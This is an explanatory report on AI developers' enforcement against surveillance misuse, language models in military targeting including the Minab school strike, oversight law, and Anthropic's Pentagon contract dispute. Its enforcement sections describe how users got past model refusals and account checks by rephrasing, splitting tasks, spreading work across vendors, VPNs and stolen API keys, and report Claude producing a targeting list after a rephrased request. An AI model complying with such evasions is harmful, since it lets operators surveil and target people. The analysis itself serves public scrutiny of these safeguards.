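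Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) attributes the falling barriers to increasingly powerful models. That is true over several years, but the operations did not need the most powerful models available. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Fable or Mythos, the model families that Anthropic guards most closely. A capability threshold high enough to single out the leading models would not have applied to any of these operations.

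### From the terms to a ban

Enforcement goes through several stages:

1. The customer accepts the policy along with the other terms of service. This gives the developer a contractual right to close the account without going to court.
2. The model refuses requests that it recognises as forbidden.
3. Classifiers scan the requests and the answers. They may check an answer before or after the user receives it, Anthropic explains.
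4. Other software summarises large numbers of conversations, so that staff can look for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal.
5. Investigators work out which accounts belong together and who is behind them. They compare what they find with public sources, and sometimes start from another company's tip.
6. The developer bans the accounts and adjusts its detection tools to recognise the same behaviour. It may also pass details to other companies and the authorities.
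7. It publishes an account of a few of the cases.

A user can keep using a model after it refuses a request. The user whom ChatGPT refused to help against Takaichi still had a working account two weeks later. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. The user, apparently a police academy student, rephrased the request, and Claude then wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included stopping them from petitioning the government and calling them in for coercive interviews.

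Models also tend to refuse the most alarming request in a series and comply with the rest. In the Syrian operation, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create large numbers of fake identities. It still ranked the candidates by how approachable they seemed and advised the user during conversations with them.

The published cases are a tiny share of all enforcement. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported in the January edition (2026) for the previous six months. These totals don't measure how much surveillance Anthropic finds, because they include accounts banned for any breach of the company's terms, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or the mass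 creation of fake accounts, and the totals don't distinguish between these.

### Reading purpose from a prompt

The main difficulty, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), is that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests.

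This works best when users explain themselves, as many of the banned users did. One told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Others told it to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call the Tibetan administration in exile illegal. The user with the travel-warning proposal put "Uyghur" in its title. A more careful user could have asked only for a system that matches transport bookings against a list of names, which an airline also needs to find passengers who are owed a refund.

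The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless users. They show that companies can catch people who describe their surveillance work openly, but provide little evidence of how often companies catch users who are less open.

Users can also split up a task, as the agency with the location records might. OpenAI saw criminals do this after ChatGPT refused to write a complete program for stealing passwords. They asked for components that were harmless by themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. A surveillance contractor could likewise ask separately for a tool to collect posts, a tool to sort them and a template for reports.

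A group can also split its work among models from different companies. OpenAI reports that the groups it bans increasingly use several models, so each developer may see only a fragment of the work. Companies partly make up for this by sharing what they find. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya. But sharing helps only after one company has recognised its fragment as suspicious.

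### Users the developer cannot see

Account review depends on the developer knowing who is behind an account. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but users there got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Companies can sometimes link disguised accounts in other ways. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Anthropic connected a group of accounts to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and they used more than 150,000 exchanges to collect Claude's answers for training another model. A police analyst who asks for a few reports a day produces much less activity in which to detect a pattern.

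Stolen credentials are harder to deal with, because a background check would examine the rightful customer, who is also a victim, and find nothing wrong. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the customer for it. The activist mixed these requests with those of the keys' rightful owners. With Claude's help, this one person broke into the systems of political organisations in Europe and built a search engine for the stolen data. It had tens of millions of entries and let anyone who found the site look up people connected to a particular political movement by name.

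Resellers put another party between the developer and the user. Anthropic found fraudulent resellers that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the Anthropic login details of people who signed up. Honest intermediaries can also make enforcement harder. If a company builds a product on Claude or GPT, or a cloud platform sells access to the model, the developer may see only one business account for thousands of users. It then depends on the intermediary to identify those users and act on complaints.

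Investigators also need records. If a developer has agreed not to keep a customer's prompts, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can review three months of requests and notice that the customer is building a watchlist. The customers who most want such an agreement may include hospitals and law firms with good reasons for secrecy, as well as agencies hiding misuse. Better enforcement means storing and reading more of customers' conversations, which is itself a form of monitoring and mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong.

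None of these methods work once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama, so the operators of the Qianyue tool may have broken two companies' rules. But OpenAI found signs of the tool in its records only because the operators used ChatGPT to work on their sales pitches and code. If they had used a local model for that work too, OpenAI would have had no accounts to investigate. Meta cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of Llama. OpenAI says that judging the tool's impact would require information from whoever operates the open models involved, who may have been the people who built the tool.

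Bans still have some effect when open models are available. The banned users had a choice of models and used ChatGPT or Claude for some of the work, which suggests that they found them better or more convenient. A ban removes that advantage until the user regains access. How much this matters depends on the task and on the gap between the best closed and open models. Sorting posts by political opinion probably requires a less capable model than sustaining a deception in Syrian Arabic.

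### The case for leaving it to the seller

A company can close an account in minutes without showing that the customer broke a law. This matters because much surveillance work is probably legal where it happens. Anthropic can stop helping a Chinese police unit compile files on petitioners, even though no American or European court can order the unit to stop. A usage policy can also fill gaps in domestic law. An American agency may not need a warrant to buy location data, but it still has to follow its AI supplier's terms.

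Developers sometimes see a surveillance operation earlier than anyone else, because people use their models to plan and build it. A privacy regulator would normally hear about a surveillance product only after someone had used it. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to sort social-media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic linked the work to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that its later stages, which might have included hacking people's devices, had reached real targets.

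The reports are also valuable because agencies rarely publish their internal manuals or status reports, but some of their staff pasted these documents into chatbots. Anthropic's findings on S2T supported a 2023 investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, which had relied on a leaked company brochure.

### The case against

The developer writes the rule, interprets it, decides whom to investigate and chooses which cases to publish. It can also change the rule at any time. It does not have to act even on a clear breach; Anthropic says only that it "may take enforcement actions". Outsiders cannot check the evidence in most cases, and some of the conclusions are tentative. For example, Anthropic has "low confidence" in its view that the user behind the Syrian operation was a contractor and not a state agency.

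The seller also has a financial interest in the outcome, since banning a ministry with a large contract could cost it far more than banning a few anonymous accounts. OpenAI's published surveillance cases all concern users linked to China. Anthropic's come from China, Iran, West Africa and the surveillance industry. This may reflect where the worst abuse is, but it may also reflect where the companies look, since OpenAI describes its aim as stopping "authoritarian regimes" from using AI to control their citizens. A democracy's police force that buys access openly is unlikely to appear in a report on "threat actors", even if it builds the same kind of database.

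A ban does very little for the people under surveillance. It does not delete the list of ten citizens whom Claude helped to single out for "control", and it gives those citizens no right to learn that the list exists, correct it or claim compensation. A data-protection law can create such rights, but an acceptable-use policy is a contract between a developer and its customer, and the people in the customer's files are not parties to it.

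## Intelligence analysis: language models in military and spy agencies

A developer that supplies a model to an army or an intelligence agency knows who the customer is but usually knows very little about how the customer uses it. Agencies run models on classified networks, so the developer's staff cannot search the prompts for misuse the way Anthropic and OpenAI did with the accounts they banned. The remaining safeguards are mostly the state's own rules on spying and war, most of which predate language models.

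### What analysts use the models for

Intelligence analysts turn raw material, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports, into assessments that others act on. Agencies disclose little about how they use AI for this work, so Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, relies on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. The campaign group thinks British agencies probably use AI to summarise and translate documents, gauge sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 publicly confirmed a few such uses, including summarising and finding key information in large amounts of data.

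Agencies want these tools because they collect far more than they can read. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the satellite company Maxar, whose chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, recalled that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

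Some of these tasks are easier to check than others. A second linguist can compare a translation with the original. But checking a summary requires reading all the source material, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A model that links records may merge two people with similar names, and the mistake affects every later search for either of them. Ranking errors are especially hard to notice because nobody reads the leads at the bottom of the list. A proposed target may depend on all of these steps.

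### How errors arise and spread

Language models sometimes invent facts and state them as fluently as true ones. To prevent unsupported claims, American intelligence standards require analysts to record where each claim in a finished report comes from, describe how credible the source is, and separate what they know from what they infer. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models can hardly meet these standards, because they generate text from statistical patterns and may answer the same question differently the next time.

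Retrieval is a partial remedy. Software fetches documents from a chosen collection, and the model then answers from them and cites them, so an analyst can look up the passage behind each claim. Just Security describes retrieval as unproven in intelligence work and notes that the US government has not disclosed whether it uses such measures.

Retrieval does not help if the document is out of date. Suppose a database entry, last verified ten years ago, describes a compound as a naval base. A model asked for a short summary may repeat this and leave out the date. The summary matches the record and the citation is genuine, but the reader does not see the date, which might have raised a doubt. If three later reports all relied on the same entry, the model may also present them as three sources that agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it was a problem long before language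 models.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes, but people tend to trust a machine's answer over their own doubts (automation bias). Reviewers may also have very little time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, as saying that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that a target is legitimate. More time would not help much if the reviewer saw only the model's summary.

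For some outputs, nobody ever learns whether the model was right. If it flags a man as a threat and he attacks no one, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. An agency can measure how often a model mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, but it has no comparable way to score predictions about people.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 data sources.

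CSIS describes how a strike can proceed on a single screen. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects a target, compares the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models were added later. Users can ask them questions in plain English, have them work through documents or look for patterns in thousands of the image models' detections, and get suggestions for what to do next. A claim that "AI chose the target" could therefore refer to different pieces of software.

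The war began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the top-priority targets and choose the weapons. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each one.

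Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She added that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

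CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed. The number of mistakes also depends on accuracy. If people choose 100 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong, they make two mistakes a day. A system that halves the error rate but proposes 1,000 targets a day makes ten.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. CSIS says Claude has powered Maven's language features, and the press has reported that the military has used it this way in Iran.

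### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

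The school building once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Air Force Times reported that the school also had its own website.

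Most of what is known about how the building became a target comes from unnamed officials. In March they told American newspapers that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had referred the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military. An official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also thought an intelligence error was probably the cause.

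Later reports describe missed chances to correct the mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software included alerts. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data. The two accounts are compatible, since an automatic alert can show that a record is old without showing what has changed. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also blamed both cuts to civilian-harm prevention staff and reliance on Palantir's system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

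Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. All of these accounts could be true, because software that recommends targets from a database will recommend a school if the database lists it as a military building. That is a fault in the software only if the software should have compared the record with newer images first.

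Reports about Claude also conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the whole Maven platform helped strike about that many, so The Decoder may have attributed Maven's total to Claude. Sources quoted by Futurism described a vaguer task, identifying "points of interest" for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target.

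Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). A developer that cannot find out how a customer used its model in a case like this can do little to enforce a rule about targeting, whatever its contract allows.

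The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but O'Connor reports that it had not done so by 26 November. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly told staff that the findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

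The strike is weak evidence about language models, because an old database entry and a hurried review could have caused it without a language model. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The Minab strike is better evidence about the limits of human review because, as Semafor points out, reviewers with the same outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

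### Whether policymakers watched the wrong weapons

Before the war, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that governments worried so much about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that they overlooked how armies were already using AI, in systems like Maven. The paper groups these uses under the military term ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance).

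Government rules focused on compute thresholds and on controlling access to model weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Almost no model had reached that figure when Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, so the requirement didn't cover the models that armies were already using. Israel had also used Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy to help select targets in Gaza, with many civilian deaths. Khlaaf and colleagues treat these systems as a precedent for how armies would use general-purpose models, although the systems were not general-purpose themselves.

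The executive order is a dated example, because developers now train larger models and President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the objection still holds. Central Command would not have learned from a report on how a developer trained Claude that a building in Minab had become a school. The frameworks' capability thresholds would not have helped either, since none of them covers intelligence analysis.

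The paper's main remedy, that developers remove personal information from training data, is less convincing. Khlaaf and colleagues propose it because a model trained on that information can connect commercial data with target lists. But in the cases known so far, the most important data came from the customer. Maven has its own data sources, and the consultant in Mali designed a system to intercept calls. Removing every name from Claude's training data would have made little difference to either.

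Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger case on security. Commercial developers train models on huge collections of web pages, where an enemy could plant false or malicious material. An army has more reason to worry about this than most customers do. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that armies trace where a model's data and human feedback came from, and study whether they could build military models without relying on commercial ones.

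### What a military safety standard would require

In a follow-up paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) consider how safe a military AI system should have to be, using nuclear power as their model. In nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a plant stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of this method, proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. The Pentagon has a similar standard for its own equipment, MIL-STD-882, which aims to eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the rest, and define how much risk is acceptable.

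Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the AI industry of "safety revisionism". They say developers borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but change what the terms mean, and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk.

A standard of this kind would apply to a particular use, but the army would have to meet it before deployment, so it would avoid the main weakness of an acceptable-use policy. The Pentagon might have to show that civilian buildings make up less than a set share of the targets Maven proposes, and that nobody can approve a target whose record is too old. Testers could measure the share of civilian buildings by running Maven on images of known buildings. The standard would be much harder to apply to a model that predicts who will become a threat, because nobody can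 say afterwards how often it was wrong.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the benchmark, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A defender of Maven could answer that commanders have to choose targets somehow, so more people would die if they refused a system that makes fewer mistakes than their staff. This objection is serious, but it depends on error rates that the public has not seen, and it assumes that the army does not use the time it saves to strike more targets.

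### Oversight by the state

A more general reply to both papers is that spying and war are lawful functions of the state that already have their own oversight. Legislators decide what agencies may collect, courts supervise some of it, and commanders answer for unlawful attacks. On this view, a software company has no mandate to decide which targets an elected government may pursue, and general AI laws should leave these matters to specialised laws, as the EU AI Act does by exempting military systems.

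AI may also help armies obey the law. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites.

The reply is reasonable about who should decide, but it works only if the oversight does. The main rules apply in different circumstances:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who checks from outside |
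|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (US) | Collecting the messages of chosen foreigners abroad | A special court approves the procedures but not the targets |
| Executive Order 12333 (US) | Collecting foreign intelligence abroad, including in bulk | No court; Congress rarely debates it |
| 2024 national security framework (US, rescinded) | Listed uses of AI | Mostly the agencies themselves |
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Developing or fielding weapons with autonomous functions | Nobody outside the Pentagon has to approve |
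| Law of armed conflict | Planning or carrying out an attack | Courts and UN bodies, usually long afterwards |
| Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | Intercepting, hacking or holding data in bulk | Judges approve the most intrusive warrants |

### American rules on collecting intelligence

Section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The NSA had nearly 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and it also collects the messages Americans exchange with them. The law lapsed in June 2026, but Just Security reports that the programme continued under earlier court approvals while Congress worked on renewing the law. Executive Order 12333 allows wider collection, with no specific target. Under one programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings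 for 30 days.

Three kinds of rules are supposed to protect Americans whose messages end up in these databases. Just Security explains how a language model could weaken each of them:

- Agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves an intelligence purpose. A model can draft such justifications in huge numbers, and the official may then sign them with little thought.
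- Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must request it, and the agency records the request. A model can often work out who the person is from the other details, with no request and no record.
- Limits on searches apply when someone enters an American's name, email address or other identifier. A model can search by meaning, so an analyst who asks who is organising a protest may get a name that nobody typed in.

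These protections apply when an analyst takes a particular action, such as filing a request or typing a name. If a model gets the same result without that action, they do not apply. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because any court analysis of AI in the Section 702 programme is classified.

The oversight had problems even before language models. The special court found "persistent and widespread" FBI violations of the Section 702 search rules, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. But the court did at least find these violations and make them known, which no judge is in a position to do under Executive Order 12333.

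### The 2024 framework and the rules on weapons

A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 came closest to addressing the harms described here. It regulated AI in national security mainly by use. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because those people had exercised their constitutional rights, or issue intelligence analysis based only on a model's output without warning the reader. Agencies that used AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike needed rigorous testing and trained staff to oversee the estimates. According to Just Security, the framework has been rescinded and its replacement is still to come. The framework was executive policy, so cancelling it did not require a vote in Congress.

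The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers less of the process. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Maven does not fit that description, because it proposes targets and a person approves them. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision at Minab too. If so, the strike hit a school despite the human judgement that the directive protects. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply to AI more broadly and include reliability and traceability, but they do not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum age for its record.

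The law of armed conflict applies to the Minab strike whatever software the planners used, and it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. But the Pentagon, which carried out the strike, is also running the official investigation. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request, according to Air Force Times. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. More than four months later, the Pentagon had still not released them.

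### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets detailed rules for surveillance by intelligence agencies, including interception, hacking and the use of large datasets about people who are mostly not suspects. A minister's warrant to use the most intrusive powers also needs a judge's approval.

Privacy International concludes that the Act has serious gaps now that agencies can use AI. It adds that the agencies can be exempt from some safeguards in data-protection, human rights and equality law. A judge who approves the collection of a dataset cannot foresee every profile a later model might build from it. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance and had little inside evidence, so its account of what the agencies do with AI is partly guesswork. Its legal findings are easier to check because the statutes are public.

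The group wants Parliament to prohibit some uses outright, especially in automated decision-making. Such a ban would need to define "decision" carefully. If the ban covered only systems that act without human involvement, an agency could comply by having an officer approve a model's list after a few minutes' review.

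## Mass surveillance at home: Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

In Britain and the United States, legislators and judges set most of the limits on what intelligence agencies may do, but Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to two of its own. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks a target without a person deciding. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

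### Looser terms with two limits

Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for government customers in stages. In June 2024 it began letting selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on domestic surveillance, weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the terms for companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

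Exceptions like these are user triggers. Anthropic banned a customer in China for profiling Uyghurs in Syria, but an American agency could presumably use Claude to profile foreigners abroad if the work counted as foreign intelligence.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model after installation or switch it off. Judge Lin therefore described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. If an agency broke the policy, Anthropic would have to find out from an official, a contractor or the press.

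For two years the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

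Such a clause replaces the seller's list of forbidden uses with the law, including any gaps in it. It also leaves the first judgement about what is lawful to the customer's own lawyers.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

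Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

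Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, began dropping Claude within days.

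Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In the memo justifying the designation, Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile" party.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allows "all lawful purposes". The first version protected Americans mainly by citing existing law, such as the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches) and Executive Order 12333. It also ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but those same legal authorities defined the limits.

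After criticism, OpenAI published stronger wording on 2 March. The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including deliberate tracking with personal information bought from commercial sources. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

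As written, this ban is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it forbids deliberately tracking even a single American, which "mass surveillance" might not include. But the ban is framed as "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. The word "intentionally" also means the ban doesn't protect Americans whose data a model processes while looking for someone else.

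OpenAI said that it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and that some of its staff with security clearances would stay involved. This could help OpenAI see misuse better than Anthropic can with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor and before OpenAI published the stronger wording.

Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work earlier in February. Hegseth told Anthropic at their meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised such concerns. A supplier's limit protects people from surveillance only if the customer cannot easily buy a similar model without that limit.

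### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding a function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding a function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
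| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in August. The word "adversary" was important to the result. She held that § 3252 targets covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms.

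The government's evidence was also thin. Its whole justification was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it and decides when to install a new one. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering. It also had not explained to Congress why milder measures would not work.

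The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under § 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks and that these refusals had stopped government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

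Much depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law requires bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read the word neutrally, as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, only a supplier's actions matter, whatever its reasons. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

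Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued from the law's wording and its history in Congress that it was a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to be a source of "manipulation". A company could then be a supply-chain risk because of a term it had openly written into its contract.

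The text supports both readings. Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. Both choices favour the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, so it is natural to read it as covering other acts of that kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the record of Congress's concerns also counts against the majority's dictionary definition.

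### Speech or contract terms

The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the different wording of the statutes cannot explain that disagreement. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions under any statute. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

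The majority relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept expanding its relationship with the company, acting only when negotiations failed. Henderson did not reach this question because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorise the designation.

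The timing is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years without trouble, and the final refusal and the public quarrel came within days of each other. Michael's memo is better evidence. According to the memo, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the public criticism, and found that it had not shown this.

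The judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's assessment of danger. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's court, however, the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model of this type, so any concern about unpredictability would apply equally to the models that replaced it.

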